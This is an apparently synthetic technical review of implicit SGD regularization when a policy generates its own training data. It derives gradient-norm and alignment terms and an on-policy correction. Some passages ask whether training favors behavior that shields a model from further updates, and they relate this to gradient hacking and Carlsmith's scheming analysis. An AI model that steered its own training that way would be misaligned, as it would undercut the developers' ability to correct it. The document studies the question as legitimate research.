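# Implicit SGD regularizers when training data depends on the policy being trained

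## What is the question, and what background does it need?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains almost every modern neural network. It takes a small batch of examples, computes which direction to move the model's parameters to do better on that batch, moves them a short distance that way, and repeats. The length of the move depends on the learning rate, or step size, written $h$. In the simplest mathematical picture, $h$ is vanishingly small and the parameters trace a smooth path. Real training takes finite steps, which make the parameters behave as though the objective had small extra terms, called implicit regularizers. Roughly, these terms steer the parameters toward regions where gradients are small and where gradients from different batches point the same way.

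Standard results on implicit SGD regularizers assume that the training examples come from a fixed pool. A lot of current training breaks that assumption. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model acts, each action receives a numerical score called the reward, and the actions and their rewards make up the next batch. Language models also train on text they wrote. In both settings, changing the parameters changes the data, and the data determine the size of the next gradient. So a regularizer that favors small gradients might also favor behavior that produces batches with little to learn from.

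### A tie between two behaviors

Suppose a language model answers math problems in one of two ways. It can give a stock reply, which always earns half a point, or attempt a worked solution, which earns a full point if correct and nothing if wrong. Its attempts currently succeed half the time, so both behaviors earn half a point on average, and the reward gives no reason to favor either.

Their effects on training differ, though. The stock reply earns exactly the average reward, and under the usual training rule, a reward equal to the average barely changes the model. An attempt always scores half a point above or below the average, so it changes the parameters every time. Over many updates, does SGD drift toward the stock reply because that reply barely changes the model?

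The tie breaks as soon as the attempts improve, because they then earn more than half a point and the reward favors them. But a push toward the stock reply during the tie would still be odd. It would mean that ordinary training contains a slight pressure toward behavior that shields the model from further training, even though nobody wrote that pressure into the objective.

### How a policy learns from its own samples

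*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) defines a policy as a function that maps states to action probabilities. The policy acts in episodes. Each episode starts from a newly sampled state and runs through a series of actions and state changes until it ends. The record of an episode is called a trajectory. The objective $J(\theta)$ is the expected total reward in one episode, where $\theta$ is the policy's parameters.

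For language models, an episode can be as short as a single action. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the only state and the entire reply as the only action. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) also describes treating each token as an action, with the reward arriving only with the last token.

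Training is on-policy when every batch comes fresh from the current version of the policy. The batch then yields an update direction

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\,(R_i-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i),$$

and the parameters move by $h\hat g$. Here $M$ is the number of episodes in the batch, $R_i$ is the reward of episode $i$, and $\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient of the log-probability is called the score, and it points in the direction that would make that action more likely. The number $b$ is the baseline, a reference value for the reward. An action that beats the baseline becomes more likely and one that falls short becomes less likely. This is REINFORCE, the earliest of the policy-gradient algorithms, which the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents as SGD with a score-based estimate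 of the gradient.

It is not obvious that reward times score should average out to the slope of $J$. For a single-action episode the proof takes a few lines, and Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give its main step. Write the objective as a sum over actions, $J=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)R(a)$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla J=\sum_a R(a)\nabla\pi_\theta(a)$. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, this equals $\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)R(a)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)$, which is the average of reward times score over actions that the policy itself samples. The baseline drops out because the scores average to zero:

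$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so whatever makes one action more likely takes probability away from the others.

To illustrate with the stock-reply case, let one parameter be the log-odds of the stock reply, and let that reply have probability 1/2. The score is then +0.5 for a stock reply and −0.5 for an attempt. The table gives the change in the parameter, in units of $h$, for a batch of one.

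| Sampled reply | Reward | Chance | Change with $b=0.5$ | Change with $b=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock reply | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Correct attempt | 1 | 1/4 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Wrong attempt | 0 | 1/4 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0 |

Both averages are zero, so the ordinary theory predicts no preference between the two behaviors. The baseline cuts the variance of the update to a third. Weaver and Tao credit Dayan with a formula for two-action problems, which gives 0.5 as the best baseline here.

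But the zero for the stock reply depends on that baseline. Without a baseline, the stock reply changes the parameter and the wrong attempt does not. So whether a behavior "barely changes the model" depends on both the behavior and the training algorithm. A real model also has many other parameters, including those that determine how good its attempts are, and the average push from attempts on those parameters need not be zero.

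The proof requires that, for a given prompt, the baseline $b$ not depend on the reply it multiplies. A common recipe draws a group of $G$ replies to one prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward, which breaks this rule because the mean includes the reply's own reward. Han and Hu show that the result differs from a correct estimator only by the factor $(G-1)/G$, or 7/8 for a group of eight, which amounts to a somewhat smaller step size.

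The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the gradient estimate is correct on average over batches collected by the current policy, though the estimate from any one batch can differ from the true gradient. This applies only to one update from one starting point. The question about the stock reply depends on what two successive updates do, which this result doesn't cover.

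### Three places the training data can come from

With a fixed dataset, such as a collection of labeled photographs, the parameters affect how well the model does on each example but not which examples it trains on.

When the current policy generates the trajectories, its parameters affect the training examples. If the probability of the stock reply rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a batch of 100 replies contains about 10 attempts instead of about 50. The policy gradient accounts for the effect of such changes on the current episode's reward. A given reply to a given prompt earns the same reward whatever the parameters are, so $J$ can rise only if the mix of replies changes, and the score measures how each reply's probability responds to the parameters. But the policy gradient has no term for how the change in data affects the next gradient.

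Purely on-policy training is somewhat idealized. Han and Hu describe typical language-model training as off-policy because one program generates the replies and another computes the gradients, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. When the programs run asynchronously, the copy of the model that generates the replies may also be out of date. Engineers correct for the mismatch by weighting samples with the ratio of the two probabilities, but they usually cap or clip that ratio, which can itself introduce bias.

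Training a model on text it wrote itself is another distinct case. The parameters determine the data, as in on-policy RL, but the training step raises the text's probability as if the text had come from outside. The nearest general theory is in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which studies predictors that change the outcomes they predict. Its examples include credit scores, where a high predicted risk leads to a high interest rate, which raises the risk of default. The paper does not discuss self-written text, but the structure is the same in that the model affects the data it is trained on.

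One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the predictor's own parameter $\theta$. With a basic bias of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.1, their formulas give 0.2 as the best parameter for the data without feedback. Retraining repeatedly on the data that results from the previous model leads to $0.2/(1-0.1)\approx 0.222$. The parameter with the lowest loss, once its own effect on the coin is included, is $0.2/(1-0.2)=0.25$. Retraining stops short of 0.25 because each round fits the parameter to fixed data. Feedback from model to data can thus change where training ends up even though no training step optimizes for that feedback.

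### Why one episode at a time

Most people who work on this expect a model that is rewarded for each episode to learn to care only about the current episode. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* makes this expectation more precise by separating two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is the natural unit the developers picked, such as one chat or one game of chess. The "incentivized episode" is the span of time over which the consequences of an action can influence the gradients. The two often coincide, but picking an intuitive episode doesn't guarantee that they will.

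He illustrates the gap with an agent that, each day, either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Each day counts as an episode. Plain policy gradients do not reinforce generosity in this example, even though a generous day makes the next day richer.

If the agent gives with probability 1/2, the score for generosity is +0.5 when it gives and −0.5 when it takes. On the day after a gift, giving earns 10 and taking earns 11, so the average update is $\tfrac12(10)(0.5)+\tfrac12(11)(-0.5)=-0.25$. After a day without a gift, giving earns 0 and taking earns 1, and the average update is again −0.25. Yesterday's gift raises today's reward by 10 whatever the agent does today, so, like a badly chosen baseline, it adds noise but cancels on average, leaving a steady push toward taking.

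Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran a very similar experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by half a point, and cooperating raises the next reward by a full point. They trained a one-parameter policy with REINFORCE, configured the algorithm to ignore all future reward, and drew learning rates between 0.01 and 1. The agents almost never learned to cooperate.

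Other algorithms gave different results on the same game. Population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and replaces the least successful with copies of the most successful, often produced cooperation. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, produced agents that cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. An agent that usually cooperates also usually benefits from having cooperated on its previous move, and Q-learning wrongly credits that benefit to the current move. Giving a reward for each episode is therefore not enough to make an agent short-sighted, because the result also depends on the algorithm.

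The REINFORCE result is evidence against a large pull toward later episodes, but much weaker evidence against a small one, because half a point of immediate reward at every step would outweigh a slight extra term. The stock-reply case uses a tie so that nothing can outweigh that term.

The arithmetic for the generous agent may miss an extra term because it treats each update separately. In real training, each step starts where the last one ended, so the combined effect of two steps includes a small contribution, proportional to $h^2$, that depends on both. The implicit regularizers arise from such contributions. Even if each gradient responds only to its own episode, the sequence of steps can therefore respond to more than that.

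If the behavior sampled now affects the next batch, and that batch affects the size of the next step, training could in principle favor behavior for its effect on later training. This would be a cross-episode incentive, somewhat like gradient hacking, in which a model acts to influence how training changes it. But the $h^2$ contribution might not create this incentive, because it could depend on both batches without depending on how the data were generated. Alternatively, it could push toward behavior that makes later updates larger.

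It is not quite clear how to classify such a term under Carlsmith's distinction. He allows that training can produce long-range goals indirectly, for example because they are simpler to represent, and he does not count this as direct pressure from later consequences. An implicit regularizer is similarly indirect, since it is a side effect of the optimizer, but this one, if it exists in the relevant form, concerns later updates.

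### How much is already known

Very little work addresses the question directly. The closest attempt is an unfinished blog post by Shigida and Yu (2025), *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF*. They take the known result that small successive steps favor aligned gradients and apply it to RL updates, which they split into one step that reinforces good replies and another that suppresses bad ones. Their algebra repeats the fixed-data derivation and has no separate term for how an update changes what the model writes next.

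Their preliminary experiment also used fixed data. A stronger model wrote good solutions to a set of math problems, and the bad solutions were copies of these with errors inserted. Training that alternated between the two kinds of step stayed stable, while training on the combined gradient quickly diverged. The alternating run also had a lower learning rate than their analysis called for, which may explain part of the difference. Both runs used AdamW, an adaptive relative of SGD.

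Ackermann and colleagues cite the implicit regularization of SGD as background, then add an explicit penalty on the length of the policy gradient to stop language models from exploiting flaws in the reward. They report better results than with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. This shows that explicitly penalizing gradient length matters in on-policy training, but leaves open whether the much weaker implicit penalty has any effect.

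Theorists have also derived implicit biases for related kinds of RL. *DR3* (2021) characterizes one for temporal-difference learning, which trains estimates of future reward instead of training the policy directly. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) relies on a weak tendency toward small parameter values in methods that train a policy and a reward estimate together. Neither result concerns a bias toward data that leaves the model unchanged.

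So anyone who wants an answer has to combine results from several areas. Optimization theory derives the implicit terms but assumes the data are fixed. Reinforcement learning theory describes exactly how the data depend on the parameters, though its central identity covers only a single update. A few recent experiments measure gradient length or gradient alignment in language models, but they don't isolate the part that passes through the model's own samples.

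## What do the implicit terms do when the training data is fixed?

Gradient descent computes the gradient once per step and uses it for the whole step, even though the gradient changes along the way. With fixed data, the implicit regularizers come from that mismatch. Accounting for the change within each step gives both the penalty on gradient norms and the preference for aligned gradients, although the two results seem at first to have opposite signs.

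The standard results concern a loss $L(\theta)$ that training minimizes. For a reward objective $J$ that training maximizes, set $L=-J$.

### One step against the smooth path

Gradient flow is the smooth path whose velocity is always $-\nabla L$. Write $g$ for the gradient $\nabla L$ and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the change in $g$ when the parameters move. At the start the velocity is $-g$. Moving at that velocity changes the gradient at the rate $-Hg$, so the velocity itself changes at the rate $+Hg$. After time $h$ the flow has therefore reached

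$$\theta(h)=\theta-hg+\frac{h^2}{2}Hg+O(h^3),$$

where $O(h^3)$ stands for leftovers that shrink at least as fast as $h^3$. A gradient-descent step lands at $\theta-hg$ and has no $h^2$ term at all.

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, handled this gap with backward error analysis, a technique from numerical analysis. Instead of treating the step as an inaccurate version of gradient flow, it looks for a slightly different smooth path that the step follows more accurately. Add an unknown correction $hf_1$ to the velocity. Over time $h$ the correction moves the endpoint by $h^2f_1$, so the new path ends at

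$$\theta-hg+h^2\left(f_1+\tfrac12Hg\right)+O(h^3).$$

This agrees with the gradient-descent step up to second order only if $f_1=-\tfrac12Hg$. The gradient of $\|g\|^2$ is $2Hg$, so $f_1=-\tfrac14\nabla\|g\|^2$, and the corrected velocity is the downhill direction of a modified loss:

$$\tilde L(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{h}{4}\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2.$$

The second term is the gradient-norm term.

For a general velocity field $f$, the same matching gives $f_1=-\tfrac12f'f$, where $f'$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. Rewriting that correction as the gradient of a penalty relied on $f$ itself being a gradient, which is true for an ordinary loss but not for every training rule.

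A one-parameter example shows the size of the correction. Suppose the loss is $L=\tfrac12x^2$, the starting point is $x=1$ and the step size is $h=0.1$. The gradient is $x$, so one step lands at 0.9. Gradient flow for the same time reaches only $e^{-0.1}\approx0.9048$, because the gradient shrinks as $x$ falls. The modified loss is $\tfrac12x^2+0.025x^2$, which is 5 percent steeper, and its flow reaches $e^{-0.105}\approx0.9003$. The modification therefore reduces the gap between the flow and the discrete step from 0.0048 to 0.0003. Halving the step size divides the first gap by about 4 and the second by about 8, consistent with errors of order $h^2$ and $h^3$.

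The penalty did not move the minimum in this example, and in full-batch training it generally doesn't, because it is zero wherever the gradient is zero. Barrett and Dherin prove that for a non-negative loss, every local minimum of $L$ is also a local minimum of $\tilde L$, so the gradient-norm term cannot help training escape a bad one. It does affect the path training takes, which matters when a model has many equally good minima and the path determines which one it reaches.

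### Signs of the penalty in trained networks

The simplest case with many minima is a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, that predicts $abx$ for an input $x$. Barrett and Dherin trained it on a single data point, which any $a$ and $b$ with the right product fit perfectly. The squared gradient norm of the loss $L$ is $2x^2(a^2+b^2)L$, so at equal loss it is smaller where $a^2+b^2$ is smaller. Training with larger step sizes ended at minima with smaller $a^2+b^2$, and the training paths were closer to the modified flow than to gradient flow.

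They then trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with six widths from 50 to 1,600 units per layer and seven learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Gradients shrink during any successful training run, so a faster run would show smaller gradients for that reason alone. To account for this, their main comparison took each network at its highest test accuracy and included only networks that fit the training data exactly. Networks trained at higher learning rates had smaller gradients, higher test accuracy and more robustness to random changes in the parameters. A ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs.

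The learning rate affects more than this term, so those correlations can't isolate its effect. As a control, Barrett and Dherin added the gradient penalty to the ResNet's objective explicitly, and test accuracy rose by more than 12 percent. The implicit version plausibly helps too, but they could choose the strength of the explicit penalty, whereas the implicit penalty's coefficient is always $h/4$.

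Their theorem covers only full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses the entire dataset. Some of their experiments used SGD and agreed with the prediction, but the derivation for small batches came a little later.

### What shuffled batches add

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) splits a dataset into $m$ batches and follows SGD through one epoch, in which each batch appears exactly once. Let batch $j$ have loss $L_j$, gradient $g_j$ and Hessian $H_j$, all evaluated at the starting parameters, and let $L$ be the average of the batch losses.

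By the time SGD reaches batch $j$, the earlier batches have moved the parameters by about $-h\sum_{k<j}g_k$. This changes the gradient of batch $j$ by about $-hH_j\sum_{k<j}g_k$. Adding up the epoch's updates gives

$$\theta_m=\theta_0-h\sum_jg_j+h^2\sum_j\sum_{k<j}H_jg_k+O(m^3h^3).$$

The double sum depends on the order of the batches. Batch $k$ comes before batch $j$ in half of all possible orders, so the average of the double sum over all orders is $\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq k}H_jg_k$.

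Gradient flow on the average loss, run for the same total time $mh$, has a second-order part of $\tfrac{h^2}{2}\sum_{j,k}H_jg_k$. That sum runs over all pairs, including each batch paired with itself. So SGD, averaged over orders, reproduces the influence of every batch on every other batch. It lacks only the terms $H_jg_j$, the influence that a batch would have on its own gradient while its own step is under way. Relative to gradient flow, the epoch therefore ends displaced by

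$$-\frac{h^2}{2}\sum_jH_jg_j=-\frac{h^2}{4}\nabla\sum_j\|g_j\|^2.$$

Spreading this displacement over the time $mh$ gives the modified loss

$$\tilde L_{\text{SGD}}=L+\frac{h}{4m}\sum_j\|g_j\|^2=L+\frac h4\|\nabla L\|^2+\frac{h}{4m}\sum_j\|g_j-\nabla L\|^2.$$

The penalty now applies to the gradient of each batch, and the right-hand side splits it into the full-batch penalty from before and a term that measures how much the batch gradients differ from one another. This second term can be large even where the average gradient is zero, so a minimum of $L$ where the batch gradients are large and point in different directions may not be a minimum of $\tilde L_{\text{SGD}}$. For batches of $B$ examples from a large dataset, the second term scales with $h/B$, so it is stronger for smaller batches.

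The formula describes the average over batch orders, and single runs deviate from it by amounts also of order $h^2$. But Smith and colleagues point out that if a second epoch visits the same batches in reverse, every pair of batches occurs once in each order, so even a single run follows the formula through order $h^2$.

To test whether the term explains the benefit of large learning rates, they trained a Wide-ResNet, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs at batch size 32, without momentum or learning-rate decay. With the ordinary loss, test accuracy peaked at a learning rate of $2^{-6}$, about 0.016. They then fixed the learning rate at $2^{-9}$, eight times smaller, and added the penalty explicitly, with a coefficient $\lambda$ in place of $h$. If the implicit term caused the benefit, the best $\lambda$ should be close to the best learning rate. The best $\lambda$ was also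 $2^{-6}$.

With the explicit penalty at that strength, the same learning rate, $2^{-8}$, also maximized both training and test accuracy. Without the penalty, the two best learning rates differed by a factor of 16. This is better evidence than the earlier correlation because the theory predicted the penalty's strength as well as its direction. The evidence still comes mostly from one small network and one dataset, although the paper also reports experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

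In another experiment, Smith and colleagues tested whether SGD generalizes well because of its finite steps or, as a popular alternative holds, because random batches add noise to the parameters. They replaced each update with $n$ smaller updates on the same batch. To first order, this preserves the total movement and its randomness but divides the implicit penalty by $n$. The best test accuracy dropped from 93.5 percent with ordinary SGD to 88.8 percent with $n=16$. If noise alone were responsible, the two accuracies should have been about equal.

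### The alignment term

A few years earlier, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018, *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*) had come across the same second-order terms while looking for starting parameters from which a network could learn new tasks quickly. Their algorithm, Reptile, takes several SGD steps on one task, moves the starting parameters part of the way toward the result, and repeats with another task.

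Suppose Reptile takes two steps on a task, with one batch for each. The second gradient comes from parameters that the first step has already moved, so it is about $g_2-hH_2g_1$. The total displacement is

$$-h(g_1+g_2)+h^2H_2g_1+O(h^3).$$

Both batches come from the same distribution, so exchanging their labels leaves the average unchanged:

$$\mathbb E[H_2g_1]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[H_2g_1+H_1g_2]=\tfrac12\nabla\,\mathbb E[g_1\cdot g_2].$$

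The second-order displacement is $+\tfrac{h^2}{2}\nabla\,\mathbb E[g_1\cdot g_2]$, which points toward parameters where the two gradients have a larger inner product. When the inner product is positive, a small gradient step on one batch also lowers the loss on the other. Nichol and colleagues used this to explain why a model learns quickly from Reptile's starting parameters, since training on some examples of a task then helps with the rest.

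The two batch labels can be exchanged here because neither batch depends on the parameters. If the first update changed the contents of the second batch, the batches would no longer be interchangeable, and the displacement would need another term.

For $k$ steps, the alignment term grows relative to the ordinary gradient in proportion to $h(k-1)$. The paper's general formulas give this term the opposite sign from its two-step formulas, but working through the paper's expansion gives the two-step sign for every $k$.

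### Two reference points

The gradient-norm result implies that SGD moves toward smaller gradients, while the alignment result implies that it moves toward larger inner products between batch gradients. When the batches are identical, this inner product is the squared gradient norm, so the two results seem to contradict each other.

The implicit terms measure SGD's displacement from different reference points. Barrett and Dherin, and Smith and colleagues, compare SGD with gradient flow. Nichol and colleagues' alignment term is what remains of SGD's displacement after subtracting $-h(g_1+g_2)$, the displacement from computing both gradients at the starting point and applying them together. The two comparisons give different results for the earlier loss $\tfrac12x^2$ with two identical batches, again starting at $x=1$ with $h=0.1$.

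| Procedure | Final $x$ | Squared gradient there |
|---|---|---|
| Both gradients computed at the start | 0.8000 | 0.640 |
| Two SGD steps | 0.8100 | 0.656 |
| Flow on the modified loss, time 0.2 | 0.8106 | 0.657 |
| Gradient flow, time 0.2 | 0.8187 | 0.670 |

The second SGD step uses a fresh slope, which is gentler than the first, so two SGD steps move less far than one double step from the start and end where the gradients are larger. Gradient flow refreshes the slope continuously, so it moves even less far and ends where the gradients are larger still. The gradient shrinks from its initial value of 1 in all three cases, so "SGD raises alignment" means only that SGD ends with more alignment than the double step.

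The algebra matches the table. To second order, SGD's displacement exceeds that of the double step by $h^2Hg=0.01x$ and falls short of gradient flow's by the same amount. Both signs also appear in a derivation by Smith and colleagues, whose expression for an epoch contains a positive multiple of the gradient of all the inner products between different batches before they subtract gradient flow.

Gradient flow is the right comparison for seeing how finite steps differ from tiny ones, while the double step is the right one for deciding between several separate updates and a single combined update. Shigida and Yu wrote about alignment because their post on gradient accumulation dealt with the second question.

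### The case of a tie

Where the average gradient is zero, neither gradient flow nor the double step moves the parameters, so SGD's displacement is the same whichever one is used as the reference point.

For example, suppose one batch has the loss $\tfrac12x^2$ and the other has the loss $-\tfrac12x^2$. The average loss is zero for every $x$, so no value is better than another. A step on the first batch multiplies $x$ by $1-h$, and a step on the second multiplies it by $1+h$. One pass over both, in either order, therefore multiplies $x$ by $1-h^2$. With $h=0.1$ and a start at $x=1$, $x$ is 0.99 after one pass and about 0.37 after a hundred.

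SGD drifts toward $x=0$, where both batch gradients vanish, even though the average loss is the same for every $x$. The gradient-norm and alignment terms explain this drift equally well, because each squared gradient is $x^2$, which is smallest at zero, and the inner product is $-x^2$, which is largest at zero. With a tenth of the step size and ten times as many passes, $x$ ends at about 0.90, so the drift is about a tenth as strong over the same total training (step size times number of steps).

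This is the fixed-data counterpart of the tie between the stock reply and the attempted solution. It supports the intuition behind that example, that SGD can break a tie in favor of parameters that receive smaller updates. The effect depends on sampling batches in shuffled passes. If they were drawn independently, the average value of $x$ would stay at 1.

### The entropic loss and flat solutions

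Recent work treats this tie-breaking as a general principle. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, take the correction that each batch would produce on its own and average it over batches:

$$F(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac h4\,\mathbb E\,\|\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta)\|^2.$$

Ziyin and colleagues call $F$ the entropic loss, by analogy with physical systems in which disorder acts like a force. Its extra term has the same form as Smith and colleagues' penalty. Part of their evidence is a ResNet-18 whose gradients grew when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. They write that only the entropic loss can explain this jump, which seems too strong, because a lower learning rate also allows training to settle in more steeply curved regions.

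*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on a problem small enough to solve by hand. Its simplest network multiplies the input $x$ by two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and is trained to reproduce $x$ from labels that equal $x$ plus random noise. Any pair with $uv=1$ minimizes the expected loss, so $u=2,\ v=\tfrac12$ does as well as $u=v=1$. But the noise produces a nonzero gradient on almost every sample, and the average squared length of that gradient is $4(u^2+v^2)$, which is 17 for the unequal pair and 8 for the equal one.

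Every batch in the experiments used fresh samples. With a step size of 0.01 and one sample per step, SGD quickly reached the curve $uv=1$, then moved slowly along it until $u$ and $v$ were both 1 or both $-1$, the points where the squared gradient is smallest.

With fresh samples, averaging the batch corrections is not a full derivation of SGD's average path, so it is worth checking the drift directly. Let $r$ be the sample's prediction error times its input. One update changes $u$ to $u+2hrv$ and $v$ to $v+2hru$. Squaring and subtracting, the cross terms cancel and leave

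$$u^2-v^2\;\longrightarrow\;(1-4h^2r^2)(u^2-v^2).$$

The gap between the squares shrinks at every step with a nonzero error, if $h$ is small enough. On the curve $uv=1$ the average of $r^2$ is 1, so at $h=0.01$ the gap shrinks by about 0.04 percent per step and halves roughly every 1,700 steps. The entropic loss predicts the same rate. So in this problem, a bias of order $h^2$ per step selects the solution, given enough steps, if nothing in the loss opposes it.

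Small gradients don't generally imply a flat solution, where the loss curves gently in every direction, though many descriptions of SGD equate the two. For a two-layer linear network, Ziyin and colleagues calculate the total curvature at the point where the entropic loss is lowest. That point is also the flattest solution when the label noise is equally strong in every direction, but it can be arbitrarily sharp when the noise is unequal.

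Consider a network that learns to copy its two inputs to its two outputs. When the noise variance on one output is a hundredth of that on the other, the formula gives a favored solution with about 2.3 times the minimum curvature. At a ten-thousandth, the figure is about 18 times. The favored solution exceeds the minimum because the penalty weights curvature in each direction by the noise in that direction. Training can reduce its gradients by making the network less sensitive in the noisy direction and more sensitive in the quiet one, but this can raise the total curvature, which weights both directions equally.

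Experiments by Arditi and colleagues agree with this account. In a 16-dimensional version of the copying task with unequal noise, SGD scaled the directions unequally, and the first layer's scaling factors matched the predicted fourth roots of the noise variances. But some other arrangements of input and label noise produced discrepancies, and according to the paper, nobody yet understands when minimizing the entropic loss predicts what SGD will find.

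Huang and Deng (2026), in their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, similarly conclude that SGD typically favors flat regions because its noise tends to be strongest in the sharpest directions, but that unequal label noise can reverse this. A preference for "small updates" therefore has to refer to the gradients that the actual samples produce, because the shape of the average loss isn't enough to determine it.

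### Where the expansion fails

All of these formulas assume that $h$ is small, and the relevant comparison is with the curvature. On the loss $\tfrac12ax^2$, each step multiplies $x$ by $1-ha$. The smooth path that matches this exactly has a decay rate of

$$-\frac{\ln(1-ha)}{h}=a\left(1+\frac{ha}{2}+\frac{(ha)^2}{3}+\cdots\right).$$

The gradient-norm term supplies only the $ha/2$ part of the correction. That is nearly all of it at $ha=0.1$, but about two thirds at $ha=0.5$. Once $ha$ exceeds 1, each step jumps across the minimum, which no smooth one-dimensional path can do. Above 2, the jumps grow and training diverges.

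Real networks often train near that last threshold. Huang and Deng describe how the largest curvature tends to rise during full-batch gradient descent until it reaches about $2/h$, a regime called the edge of stability. Batch noise usually keeps SGD at lower curvature, but the modified loss may still describe training poorly in the sharpest directions. Smith and colleagues state that their analysis does not capture oscillations close to instability.

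The number of steps also matters, but more for some versions of the result than others. After ten steps on $\tfrac12x^2$ from $x=1$ with $h=0.1$, SGD is at 0.349 and the modified flow is at 0.350. The modified flow stays accurate because it recomputes its correction as the parameters move. The alignment formula relies on a second-order expansion around the starting point, which gives 0.45 here. Nichol and colleagues therefore restrict their formula to cases where the step size times the number of steps is small.

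The epoch-long derivation by Smith and colleagues has a similar restriction. It requires $mh$ to be small, an assumption they call extreme. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at their batch size of 32 and best learning rate of $2^{-6}$, $mh$ is about 24. Their experiment's success suggests that the formula remains informative well outside the range where the derivation guarantees it, but doesn't explain why.

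Finally, the derivations assume that the loss can be differentiated enough times. The networks in the MNIST experiments used ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, so even there the theorem applies only between kinks. The formulas describe plain SGD with a constant step size, and adaptive optimizers such as Adam have different correction terms.

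## What changes when a reinforcement learning policy collects its own data?

The fixed-data derivation compares one finite step with a smooth path, and it works for any step that follows the gradient of a smooth function. A policy's expected reward $J(\theta)$ is such a function, even though the policy generates the trajectories that $J$ averages over. The gradient-norm penalty therefore also applies to reinforcement learning if each update uses the exact policy gradient, which an infinitely large batch would give.

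The difference lies in how the parameters can reduce the penalty. On fixed data, a smaller gradient requires a model that responds differently to the same examples. An on-policy model can also shrink its average gradient by sampling other examples. (Finite batches add noise, which brings in terms of its own that exact averages leave out.)

### The on-policy modified objective

Write $g=\nabla J(\theta)$, so that one update moves the parameters to $\theta+hg$. Setting $L=-J$ in the result of Barrett and Dherin gives the modified objective

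$$\tilde J(\theta)=J(\theta)-\frac h4\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2,$$

and the modified flow climbs it with velocity

$$\nabla J-\frac h2\,\nabla^2J\,\nabla J .$$

To this order, the velocity at $\theta$ equals the ordinary policy gradient at $\theta-\tfrac h2g$, which is half a step behind. A finite step uses the gradient from its starting point throughout, so on average that gradient is half a step out of date.

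The reward can be a non-differentiable pass-or-fail check, because the derivation only differentiates the probabilities of trajectories. A softmax policy exponentiates one number per action and normalizes the results into probabilities, so the trajectory probabilities are smooth in the policy's parameters as long as those numbers are.

Theorists usually treat the gap between finite policy updates and the policy-gradient flow as an error to control. For example, *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) bounds the effect of finite updates and describes the update as a first-order approximation of the flow. The correction above is the next term in that approximation, so it also gives the direction of the error.

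This modified flow is not the only one that matches a step to second order. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, point out that a single step determines the correction only at the parameters where the step begins. One may therefore hold one of the two gradients in the penalty at its starting value $g_0$. For a policy, this gives the objective

$$J(\theta)-\frac h2\,\nabla J(\theta)\cdot g_0,$$

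which has the same correction at the start of the step and is easier to take apart.

### The part that runs through the data

Let $P_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability of trajectory $\tau$, let $s(\tau)=\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)$ be its score, and let $b$ be a constant baseline. The policy gradient is the average of $(R-b)s$, so the inner product in the last formula is the average of

$$a(\tau)=(R(\tau)-b)\,s(\tau)\cdot g_0 .$$

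This number, the trajectory's alignment, is the inner product of the trajectory's contribution to the update with the average gradient. At the start of the step, the alignments average to $\|g_0\|^2$.

Changing the parameters changes the average alignment in two ways. The same trajectories get different scores, and the policy samples different trajectories. The product rule keeps these apart:

$$\nabla^2J=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(R-b)\,\nabla^2\log P_\theta\big]}_{\text{frozen-data part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(R-b)\,s\,s^{\mathsf T}\big]}_{\text{distribution part}} .$$

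Multiplying the distribution part by $-\tfrac h2g_0$ gives its contribution to the velocity, $-\tfrac h2\,\mathbb E[a(\tau)\,s(\tau)]$. This is an ordinary policy gradient with $-\tfrac h2a(\tau)$ in place of the reward, so the distribution part makes trajectories with high alignment less likely than they would be under gradient flow. A trajectory that earns exactly the baseline has zero alignment because it contributes nothing to the update. Zero is below the average alignment whenever there is anything to learn, so the distribution part makes such a trajectory more likely.

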